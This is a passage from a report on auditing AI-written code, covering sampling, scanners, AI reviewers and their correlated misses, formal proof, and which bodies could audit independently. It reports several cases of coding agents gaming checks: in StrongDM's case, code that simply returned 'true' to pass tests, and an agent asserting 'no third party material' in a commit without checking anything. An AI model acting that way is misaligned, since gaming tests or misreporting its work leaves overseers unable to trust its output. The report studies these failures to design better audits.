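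### Principles that resist testing

AISVS deliberately avoids some difficult principles. OWASP's *Preface* requires that an auditor be able to check every requirement objectively, and it excludes subjective guidance from the standard. This makes verdicts more consistent but leaves out things that users care about.

One principle is maintainability, meaning how easily people can change the code later. Tools can measure function length or code duplication, but an agent could split one long function into ten short ones that are harder to follow. A more direct test would be to give a programmer who is new to the project a realistic change to make, then check how long it took and what broke. The result would depend on the programmer and the task, and the test would cost too much to repeat for every release.

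The hard part of auditing for fairness is choosing the criterion. Suppose the booking product offers cancelled appointments to whoever answers a text message first, and 60% of patients under 40 get an earlier appointment this way, compared with 30% of those over 75. An auditor can measure that gap, but whether it is unfair depends on whether the clinic owes every age group the same chance or should give priority to the patients who most need to be seen. The clinic has to decide that, preferably with its patients, before an auditor can test whether the product is fair.

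The Bank of Thailand expects banks to use AI according to principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and Kang matches these principles to an audit trail. An audit trail can support accountability, but it would not show that a lending rule treats applicants fairly. Kang does say that the tiers govern how teams write and release code, not how AI systems behave in use, and that matching a requirement to a control isn't the same as complying with it.

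Fitness for purpose is easier to break into parts that can be checked separately. On the platform that the untrained developer built for a healthcare practice, an auditor could test the backup by deleting a trial copy of the data and restoring it. The receptionists who used the scheduling screen could say whether it suited the way the practice worked, which no such test would show.

For principles like these, an auditor can still check that a named person made the judgement, gave reasons and heard from the people affected. The audit report should keep that finding separate from the test results, so that nobody mistakes "the clinic considered fairness" for "the product is fair".

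### The objection that checklists reward paperwork

When a list of criteria decides who passes, teams have a reason to satisfy the list instead of making their software safer. Booth and colleagues seem aware of this, since they write that they do not intend the SSDF as a checklist. The Apache Software Foundation warns that a project whose maintainers merge agents' work without reviewing it "has the paperwork and not the protection". It also considers a rule nobody follows worse than no rule, so it advises projects to delete any they won't enforce.

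Coding agents make this problem worse. When a programmer had to write a risk assessment by hand, the document was at least a sign that somebody had spent time on the risks. An agent can now produce one in seconds, along with review notes and reasons for approval. In the foundation's example, an agent writes "no third party material" in a commit message without checking anything, and the record still looks considered.

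Dropping the list would not help much, because the verdict would then depend on the auditor's personal judgement, which a developer could not predict and nobody else could repeat. It is better to choose items that a careless team would find hard to satisfy, such as a test that the booking product refuses patient A's request for patient B's record. Anyone can sign an approval, but passing that test requires a working permission check, at least for that request. Where a criterion can only be met with a document, the auditor should compare a sample of the documents with what happened, for example by looking in the code for a permission check described in the review notes.

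Teams can also prepare for tests. If the freelancer knew the exact requests in advance, an agent could write code that refused only those. An auditor should therefore publish the criterion but choose new requests for each test.

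## How could an auditor check more code than people can read?

An auditor who can't read all of a developer's code can read part of it or use software to examine the whole. A random sample shows roughly how often the code breaks a rule, but will probably miss a rare flaw. Scanners and AI reviewers can check all of the code, but they raise false alarms and overlook some real problems. A formal proof can rule out a particular failure in every case, but only if someone has stated exactly what the code should do.

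### Reading a random sample

Suppose a project merges 50,000 changes in a year and an auditor reads 300 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of all the changes broke the auditor's rule, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a stricter limit, the sample has to grow in proportion:

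| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean changes needed | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 7,500 hours |

The 15 minutes are an assumption, but at that speed the last row would take one person almost four years.

As long as the sample is a small part of the project, the project's size has little effect on how many changes auditors need to check. If they find no defects in a sample of 300 changes, they can put the same upper limit on the defect rate whether the project has 50,000 changes or five million, so an audit need not cost more as agents write more code.

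The number of flaws that could remain still grows with the number of changes. At a rate of 1%, 50,000 changes would include 500 faulty ones, and a single missing permission check was enough to expose the clinic's patients. If the lookup function had been the only faulty change among the 50,000, a sample of 300 would have had a 0.6% chance of including it. Sampling is better for measuring habits, such as how often someone other than the author approved a change, than for finding one dangerous mistake.

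The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If readers miss one flawed change in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Developers must also be unable to predict which changes will be sampled. The auditor could fix the list of changes first and then draw from it by a method that anyone can repeat, such as one that uses the numbers from a later public lottery.

### Sampling weighted by risk

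A plain random sample gives a corrected spelling the same chance of selection as a rewritten login page. An auditor can instead sort the changes by risk and read a larger share of the risky ones. In this example, 500 of 10,000 changes affect logins, permissions or payments, and the auditor has time to read 300:

| | Plain sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk changes read (of 500) | about 15 | 200 |
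| Other changes read (of 9,500) | about 285 | 100 |
| Chance of reading one particular high-risk change | 3% | 40% |
| Chance of reading one particular other change | 3% | 1% |

To estimate the overall failure rate, the auditor then has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of the project. With 4 failures among the 200 high-risk changes (2%) and 1 among the 100 others (1%), the estimate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.05%. Dividing 5 failures by 300 would give 1.7%, which is too high because high-risk changes make up two-thirds of the sample but only 5% of the project.

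Weighting only helps if the risk ratings are roughly right. Kang's rules could have put the clinic's lookup function in the lowest tier, so an auditor should always read some changes that look harmless.

OpenAI targeted risky code in a similar way when it searched the Linux kernel for flaws in 2026. AI agents first picked out 2.8 million promising lines, about 7% of the code, and then searched only those, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). This saves money when the aim is to find flaws, but it doesn't estimate how many remain in the other 93%.

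### Scanning every change

A scanner can examine every change, but people still have to investigate what it flags. Take a million changes of which 1% are flawed, and a scanner that catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flawed changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 |

Investigating all 58,500 alarms at 15 minutes each would take about 14,600 hours, and only 15% of the alarms are real. A scanner that caught 99% of the flawed changes would find 900 more but would still raise 49,500 false alarms. Reducing the false alarms would help more. If the scanner wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound changes instead of 5%, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real.

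A language model might be able to do some of this filtering. Surikov cites a system by Agrawal and Ahi in which a model judged each scanner alarm against the surrounding code and cut false alarms by 91%. The same cut here would leave about 4,500 false alarms. But the model may also dismiss real alarms, so an auditor should read a sample of the alarms it dismissed.

Even the unimproved scanner is useful, because only about 0.1% of the changes it doesn't flag are flawed, a tenth of the original rate. But this reduction applies only to the kinds of flaw it looks for. If none of its rules covers who may read a patient's record, a missing permission check is as likely to go undetected as before.

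Automatic repairs also need checking. When Surikov had Claude models repair their own code using an AI reviewer's comments, scanner findings fell by 42% on average. Adding the scanners' findings to the comments increased the reduction to 57%. But depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a kind of finding that the code didn't have before. The same two scanners measured the results, so a repair that hid a flaw from them without fixing it would have counted as a success.

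A scanner's owner can estimate how much it misses by running it on code with flaws that people have already found. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI-based scanner, MDASH, found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and 100% in another. These figures are encouraging but probably too favourable, because such tests include only flaws that somebody managed to find, and a model's training data may contain the published fixes, a problem Endor Labs discovered in its own test.

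### What AI vulnerability searches have found

AI agents can look for flaws that no scanner rule describes. An agent reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and tries to write an input that triggers the fault. Anthropic (2026) searches open-source projects this way and has six outside security firms check some of the results. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every security issue before a maintainer received it. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* gives running totals. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a search of the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

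| Search | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | 629 |
| Trail of Bits, 70 codebases | 2,036 potential bugs reported | No separate total | 466 |
| OpenAI, Linux kernel, November 2026 | 1,724 (from OpenNET) | 948 with a working attack that takes full control | Patches written for all 948 |

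The outside firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, a far better rate than the scanner's in the example above. But they have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones, so false alarms may be more common among the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94% also includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers don't plan to fix.

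Maintainers fix flaws much more slowly than auditors find them. They had patched 12% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic sent them, and had merged fixes for 23% of those from Trail of Bits. Some of the reports are recent, but maintainers were already short of time in May, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that some had asked the company to slow down.

Rushing the repairs could cause new failures. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. It also cites outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority as a sign that hurried patches are breaking systems, though this evidence is only suggestive.

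How many false alarms reach a maintainer depends on who checks the findings first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The sole maintainer of radare2, a hobby project with over a million lines of code, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), each came with steps to reproduce the fault, and none seemed to be a false alarm. The curl team confirmed far fewer of its reports from the same service as vulnerabilities, but it considered most of the others ordinary bugs rather than false alarms.

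None of these totals shows how many flaws the searches missed. Earlier in the year, pancake had fixed all the bugs that an OpenAI tool found, and Anthropic's scanner still found 372 more. A few of those may have been in code added after the OpenAI search, but if a single AI search finds no flaws, an auditor should treat that as weak evidence that the code has none.

The Linux search cost $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. That is about 43 cents for each of the 2.8 million lines searched. The total includes the attacks and patches but not the time of the people who, according to OpenNET, checked each one. At the same rate, searching a volunteer's 20,000-line library would cost about $8,600, which is cheap for an audit but a lot for a volunteer to pay.

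### AI reviewers that accept or reject code

An AI reviewer can also give a verdict on a single change. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models short Python and Java programs and asked whether each one met a written requirement. When the models gave only a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, those rates were 5.9% and 0.8%. The extra false alarms may be acceptable, since 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests.

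At the verdict-only rates, a reviewer would correctly reject 9,900 of the million changes in the scanner example and wrongly reject about 36,600. Although it catches 99% of flaws, almost four out of five of its rejections would be wrong, because flawed changes are so rare.

Real changes are also harder to judge than these exercises, and the models may have seen some of the exercises in training. Performance also varies between models. Farrag cites a study by Mahmud in which 12 models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

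Farrag had to correct the answer key as well. The published code for verifying one set of exercises never ran its own tests, and 79 programs that had passed a first audit later turned out to have defects. Anyone who measures an AI reviewer against a faulty key will count some of its correct verdicts as mistakes.

### When reviewers miss the same flaws

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same flaws. If each misses a share *m* of the flaws, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

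*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

For two reviewers who each miss 20%, the results are:

| Correlation | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a flaw that gets past one reviewer has a 60% chance of getting past the other.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives a rough idea of how correlated two models' misses are in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model missed 94 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common (94 × 86 / 150). They had 65 in common, a correlation of about 0.3.

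Together, the two models found 85 errors, while two sessions of Claude found 64. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the models differed, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well. A program decided which errors each reviewer had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

Models from different companies are probably less likely to miss the same flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Both studies used benchmark questions rather than code reviews, but they are a reason not to assume that better reviewers will be more independent.

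When two reviewers agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to expose some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer, by pairing each claim with its opposite. For the clinic's function, an auditor could ask each reviewer to judge "every caller who receives a record has permission to read it" and, separately, "some caller can receive a record without permission". Exactly one is true, so two reviewers who each accept both statements must have made the same mistake.

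Even AI reviewers from different companies can lack the same knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested four models, two of them based on Anthropic's, on five functions that each broke a rule from a specialised field. The prompts did not state the rules. One function broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis, and all four models missed the error in all five attempts. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude confidently described the wrong values as the official rule every time.

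Tests based on the written rules caught all five errors. They had an unfair advantage, because their author knew where the errors were, and the experiment was very small. But the argument for such tests is sound, because a reviewer can't tell from code alone that it breaks a rule written somewhere else. A second AI reviewer would not have helped the clinic much if nobody had told either reviewer whether the library or the booking product was supposed to check permission.

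### A healthcare platform where agents checked agents

The woman without software training who built a platform for a healthcare practice relied on AI reviewers every day. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records. One agent wrote the code, and another reviewed each change without seeing the conversation that had produced it. She sometimes had other agents inspect larger parts of the system. She tried changes on a private copy before approving their release, and the agents had no access to the live system's data.

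Ferris and Bonilla do not count the bugs that the reviewing agents caught or missed, so their study has no catch rate. They compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security concerns, which the person who built the checks had not consulted when building them. The project had checks for 69 of the 84 items. This is a good result for someone without training, but it doesn't show whether the checks worked.

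Several checks didn't:

- Backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report based its pass rate only on checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks had crashed and the other 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

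These failures happened because the checks measured the wrong thing or did not run, and their output looked fine anyway. The builder and its reviewers were all Claude models and may have shared blind spots, but the faulty checks are a simpler explanation. An auditor can catch some faulty checks by listing every check that should run and treating a missing result as a failure.

The woman also recreated failures on purpose to see whether her tests caught them. An auditor could check an AI reviewer the same way, by planting flaws in a copy of the code. If the reviewer found 90 of 100 planted flaws, its miss rate for flaws of that kind would probably be between 6% and 17%. It might miss a larger share of real flaws, because they may differ from the ones the auditor chose to plant.

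### StrongDM's ban on human review

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, has given up reading code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes the rules that the company's three-person AI team published in February 2026, which bar people from writing or reviewing code. Instead, people write specifications and choose test scenarios that each describe how a customer would use the product. The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, and an AI system judges how often the product did what the customer needed.

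StrongDM hides the scenarios from the agents that write the code because its agents previously wrote code that simply returned "true", which passed the tests but did nothing useful.

Stanford Law School objects that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Evidence on correlated errors supports this concern, but people still choose the test scenarios, so the tests do not rely on AI alone.

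For a security product, the scoring seems a bigger problem. A satisfaction score measures how often the product works for ordinary customers, but an attacker needs to find only one request that makes it fail, and can then repeat it. A booking product that behaved properly in 99.9% of scenarios could still give every patient's record to someone who found the remaining 0.1%. New hostile tests from an outside auditor would measure security better than the score does.

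### Proving that code meets a specification

Formal proof replaces most of the reading with a mathematical argument. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A proof then shows that the program does this in every possible case, and a separate program, called a checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before it.

For the safer version of the clinic's function, the specification could be: "For every caller *c* and record number *n*, if `get_record(c, n)` returns a record *r*, then `may_read(c, r)` is true." The proof is short:

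1. The function returns a record on only one line.
2. The program reaches that line only if the permission test above it has not raised an error.
3. The test raises an error whenever `may_read` is false.
4. So whenever the function returns a record, `may_read` is true.

The argument covers every caller, so nobody has to think of the right one to test. This argument has four steps, so a person can follow it without help, but an automated checker can follow arguments with millions of steps.

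In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 21 working years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can trust the result without reading the whole proof if they read the theorem's statement and definitions, make sure that the proof adds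 no assumptions of its own, and trust the checker.

An auditor could trust millions of lines of AI-written code in the same way if there were an equally clear statement of what to prove. Mathematicians didn't need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to agree on what it says. But a clinic may never have written down exactly who can read a patient's record, such as whether a parent can read a teenager's, or whether a nurse who moved to another clinic yesterday or an emergency doctor who has never treated the patient can read it. The proof above holds even if `may_read` gives the wrong answer in all of these cases, and the right answers may change next year.

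A specification can also leave something out. A function that refused every caller would satisfy the specification above, much as "return true" satisfied StrongDM's tests. A second rule would have to require that permitted callers get their records. Neither rule covers another part of the product that reads the database directly, or a thief who signs in with a patient's password.

Ferris and Bonilla compare coding agents with compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. In the 1950s, the language FORTRAN automated work that people had done by hand, and checking every instruction became less practical. Engineers came to rely on standard test suites instead, and much later on compilers with a proof of correctness, which show that people can prove things about large and useful programs. But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of code written in a precise language,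 while a coding agent has to work out what someone meant by a request in ordinary English.

People should therefore spend their reading time on the specification first, especially if an agent wrote it. It has to be much shorter than the code, or reading it saves no time. In the booking product, proof makes sense for the few lines that decide who may see a record, and much less for the look of the scheduling screen. An agent could write both the code and the proof, but someone who knows how the clinic works should read the rule behind `may_read` and test it on awkward cases, such as the nurse who moved yesterday.

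## Which bodies could do the auditing, and what would keep them independent?

Besides good methods, an auditor needs access to the code, an income and a way to impose consequences when code fails an audit. Seven kinds of organisation already have some of these, but those with the most power over individual developers tend to be the least independent.

| Body | Access to code | Competence | Independence | Reach over individual developers | Consequences it can impose |
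|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting and app-building platforms | Source code, its history and sometimes the chats behind it | Good at automatic scanning | Weak if they also sell the coding agent | Everyone who publishes there | Block a release or close an account |
| App stores | The finished app, but not its source code or server | Good at spotting fraud and broken apps | Mixed, since they earn money from apps they admit | Everyone who wants to be in the store | Reject or remove an app, close an account |
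| Open-source foundations | Public source code and discussions | Varies; they often hire a firm | Fairly good for projects they don't run | Only projects that join or accept help | Withhold money or endorsement |
| Security audit firms | Whatever the client provides | High | Weak when the client chooses and pays them | Only their clients | A bad report, if the client lets them publish it |
| Outside assessors under EU product law | Technical documents and the product | Still developing | Required by law, but the manufacturer chooses and pays | Almost none | Refuse a certificate that some products need |
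| National cyber agencies | Whatever the law lets them demand | High, with few staff | Free of developers' money | Little over hobbyists | In some countries, order a product off the market |
| Makers of coding agents | The code and the session that produced it | High | Very weak, since they would judge their own product | All their users | Restrict the agent or close an account |

### Platforms and app stores

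Apple already screens software from individual developers on a large scale. A hobbyist's app must pass the same kind of review as a bank's before appearing in the App Store. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9.1 million submissions, about 175,000 a week, of which the company rejected 2.1 million (23%). In 2024, Apple reviewed 7.8 million and rejected 25%, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Both people and AI review submissions. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that fraudulent apps still occasionally get through.

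Apple can also punish developers by closing their accounts. It closed 193,035 in 2025, nearly all for fraud. Developers can appeal the removal of an app, but few succeed. Apple received 26,305 of these appeals and restored 423 apps. It says the number restored is low because most of the appeals concerned illegal or fraudulent apps.

This review does not audit the code, however, because developers send Apple the finished app and keep the source code. Many apps also do much of their work on a server that Apple's reviewers never see. Apple rejected nine times as many submissions for performance, including crashes and unfinished features, as for safety, and its safety rules mostly cover harmful content. If the clinic's booking product had come with an iPhone app, a reviewer could have opened an appointment and seen nothing wrong, because the missing permission check was on the server.

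Code-hosting sites have access to the source code and can impose rules on individuals. In 2023 GitHub began requiring people who contribute code to use a second login step. It could also require an audit before a heavily used library publishes a new release. But GitHub sells Copilot, which writes code and can now approve it, so a strict audit could make its own product look bad.

App-building platforms could catch some simple mistakes before an app goes online. *Cyber* (2026), from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose owner said he "didn't write one line of code". The security firm Wiz found that its misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens and 35,000 email addresses. An automatic test could have tried to read the database without signing in. But the platforms have a commercial reason to keep publishing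 quick and easy, so an outsider should check how well their tests work.

### What smart-contract audits achieve

Security firms already read source code, and one of their most public markets is smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money according to fixed rules. Many projects pay for an audit and publish the report. *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025) puts the price at $5,000 to more than $50,000 and the time at a few days to several months. Even at $5,000 per audit, checking all of Apple's 9.1 million submissions would cost about $45 billion, so an auditing body must choose a small share of the code to check.

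Audited contracts still fail. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 thefts and other attacks between January 2022 and March 2026, and reports that 105 (48%) hit projects with at least one public audit. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) reports earlier audits for 68 of 135 incidents (50%) in the first half of 2026. These percentages are not failure rates for audited projects, because neither study counted the audited projects that nobody attacked.

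Zhou and colleagues did count them. In *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on blockchain finance, they matched 776 projects with records of audits and of attacks up to April 2022:

| | Projects | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.1% |
| Not audited | 213 | 33 | 15.5% |

An audited project was about a quarter as likely to be attacked as an unaudited one. Audited projects still made up 41% of those attacked (23 of 56), because 73% of all the projects had an audit.

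Audits seem likely to reduce the risk of an attack, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can cut the risk by a factor of four. Their data can't establish this, because projects that pay for an audit may also hire better programmers and test more. The estimate could also be too low, because the audit records date from June 2022 and a project that bought its first audit after an attack would count as audited.

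Most of the failures after an audit involved something the auditors had not examined. Gattermayer and colleagues read the public audit reports for their 68 incidents and found that the attack was outside the scope of every audit in 46 cases and within the scope of at least one in 20. They could not classify the other two. In one of the 46, the weak point was a script from another company on the project's website. In the largest theft in Beyer's data, $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit, auditors had examined the contract but not the screen on which staff approved transactions. Attackers tricked the staff into approving a disguised change.

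Beyer and two of the three people who wrote the ack3 study work for firms that sell audits, so they have an interest in finding that auditors were not to blame. In Gattermayer and colleagues' study, only one person classified each incident. Beyer places nine of the twelve largest losses at audited projects outside the usual scope of an audit, but one of the nine was a reentrancy flaw, a well-known coding mistake that auditors look for. The general finding that auditors were not to blame is still plausible, because code audits aren't meant to prevent password theft.

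For AI-written code, this means an audit report should state which version and parts of a system it covers. An audit of the clinic's library would not have covered the booking product. Reports also go out of date. In the 20 cases where the attack was within scope, the closest audit was typically 18 months old, and a developer with a coding agent can replace most of a library in that time.

### Foundations and makers of coding agents

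Foundations can pay for audits that a volunteer could not afford. In 2022 OpenSSF gave a grant for Trail of Bits to audit curl. Stenberg reported that several hundred hours of work led to two CVEs. The project published far more CVEs in 2026, and while some of those flaws may be newer than the audit, probably not all are. A single audit, even by a respected firm, can therefore miss many flaws.

The funder and the auditor were both independent of curl's maintainers, which is better than the usual arrangement for smart contracts. But foundations choose which projects to help, and they favour famous ones. They would probably never have noticed the clinic's library. A foundation also has little power over a project that ignores the report.

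Among the possible auditors, only the makers of coding agents know what happened during the session. Their records could show whether the freelancer asked about permission, which files the agent read and whether anyone ran the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI already search other people's code for flaws. But a company that declares its own agent's code unsafe may lose customers, and its AI reviewer may miss the same flaws as its AI programmer. These companies would be more useful for providing evidence than for judging the code. With the developer's consent, they could give a signed session record to an outside auditor, who would still need to protect any private data in it.

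### Outside assessors under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will require manufacturers to show that their products meet its security requirements from 11 December 2027. Some of them will need a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU country has designated for the purpose. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies* (2026), an unofficial guide, sets out the categories, to which the table adds some examples:

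| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, web browsers | The manufacturer, if it fully applies a recognised EU standard or certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls | A notified body or another approved outside route |
| Critical | Smartcards | The strictest rules, which may come to include a mandatory European certificate |

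Open-source products in the two "important" classes may use self-assessment if the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation.

A notified body can either examine a product's design, after which the manufacturer confirms that what it sells matches, or assess the manufacturer's whole quality system. The second approach seems better suited to code that agents change every day, because an assessor who approves one version has seen little of the next. However, the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026) records that participants at a June meeting expected most requests to be for design examinations.

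cyberresilienceact.eu found no notified bodies, the assessors designated under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), when it last checked the official database on 8 September 2026. Under the European Union's *Article 35 Notification* (2024), member states need only "strive" to have enough of them by 11 December 2026. The first European standard supporting the CRA came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Until a standard covers their type of product, manufacturers in class I who have no suitable certification scheme will also need a notified body, which will increase demand.

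Even a full set of assessors would not have examined the clinic's lookup function. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that people who contribute code to an open-source project without controlling its releases are not responsible for it under the CRA. The Act also does not cover individuals who give software away. It generally does not cover software that customers use remotely without installing anything, which may exclude the booking product. If the clinic did install the product, it would most likely be in the default category, and the company could assess its own product.

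### Attestations for open-source software

The CRA could also bring auditing to volunteers' code. The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess an open-source project against some or all of the law's requirements. A company that builds the project into a product could then use the attestation in its own checks.

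No such programme exists yet. In June the European Commission was waiting for a final report on the subject from a consultancy, Null Point Studio. The timeline in the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* pages gives no date for the programme.

Open-source organisations disagree about whether the scheme would help. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, makes the case that standard security information would save manufacturers from repeating the same checks, and that the scheme could bring projects long-term funding. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, worries that self-attestation could upset the law's intended balance, in which volunteers develop the code and manufacturers answer for their products. OpenSSF adds that a statement about a project soon goes out of date as the project's components change.

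The dispute over who may issue attestations is about independence. An Eclipse Foundation project proposes letting stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, write them. A steward knows the code well, but its statement about its own project would be a first-party audit. A participant on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list asked why there should be any limit on who issues attestations, when a manufacturer can already commission a private assessment from whomever it likes. One possible answer is that a private assessment affects only the company that paid for it, while hundreds of companies might rely on a public attestation. It would be reasonable to let anyone issue a public attestation if it names the issuer, the version it covers and whoever paid for it.

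### National cyber agencies

Government agencies have legal powers and don't depend on developers for income. Germany's BSI chairs the group of national authorities that will enforce the CRA, and these authorities can act against unsafe products already on sale. They could not examine every product, and most of their powers apply to businesses. An agency may also have its own reasons to keep quiet about a flaw. The UK's NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence service that can exploit flaws in other people's software.

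A government can also put pressure on small suppliers through their customers, without inspecting the suppliers itself. In November 2025, ICAEW reports, UK ministers asked large businesses to require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate backed by the NCSC. But the certificate covers five controls, such as firewalls and software updates, and would not reveal a missing permission check in the supplier's own product. The freelancer also had no customer to ask for a certificate, because he or she supplied the library for free.

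These agencies would probably do more good by supervising auditors than by auditing code themselves. A few specialists could affect the quality of thousands of audits by repeating a sample of them.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

An auditor that depends on its client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Economists tested a remedy in Gujarat, a state in western India where highly polluting plants have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the existing rules, plants chose and paid their own auditors, but the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making the measurements up.

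Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
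3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look believable. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so the same firms reported more honestly when the plant neither chose nor paid them and someone might repeat their work.

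The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

We can't tell which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy payments helped on their own.

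### Would this work for code?

One advantage of re-checking code rather than pollution is that a second auditor can examine exactly the same version of a program, while a factory's emissions change from week to week. If a pool re-checks 20% of audits at random, a firm that has faked five reports has a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵).

Comparing the two results is harder for code, though. Two careful auditors should get similar pollution readings, but they can find different flaws in the same code, so one missed flaw doesn't show that the first auditor was dishonest. The pool could instead judge firms over many audits, and could plant known flaws in some of the code it sends them. If a firm claims to have run a particular test, the re-checker can run it again.

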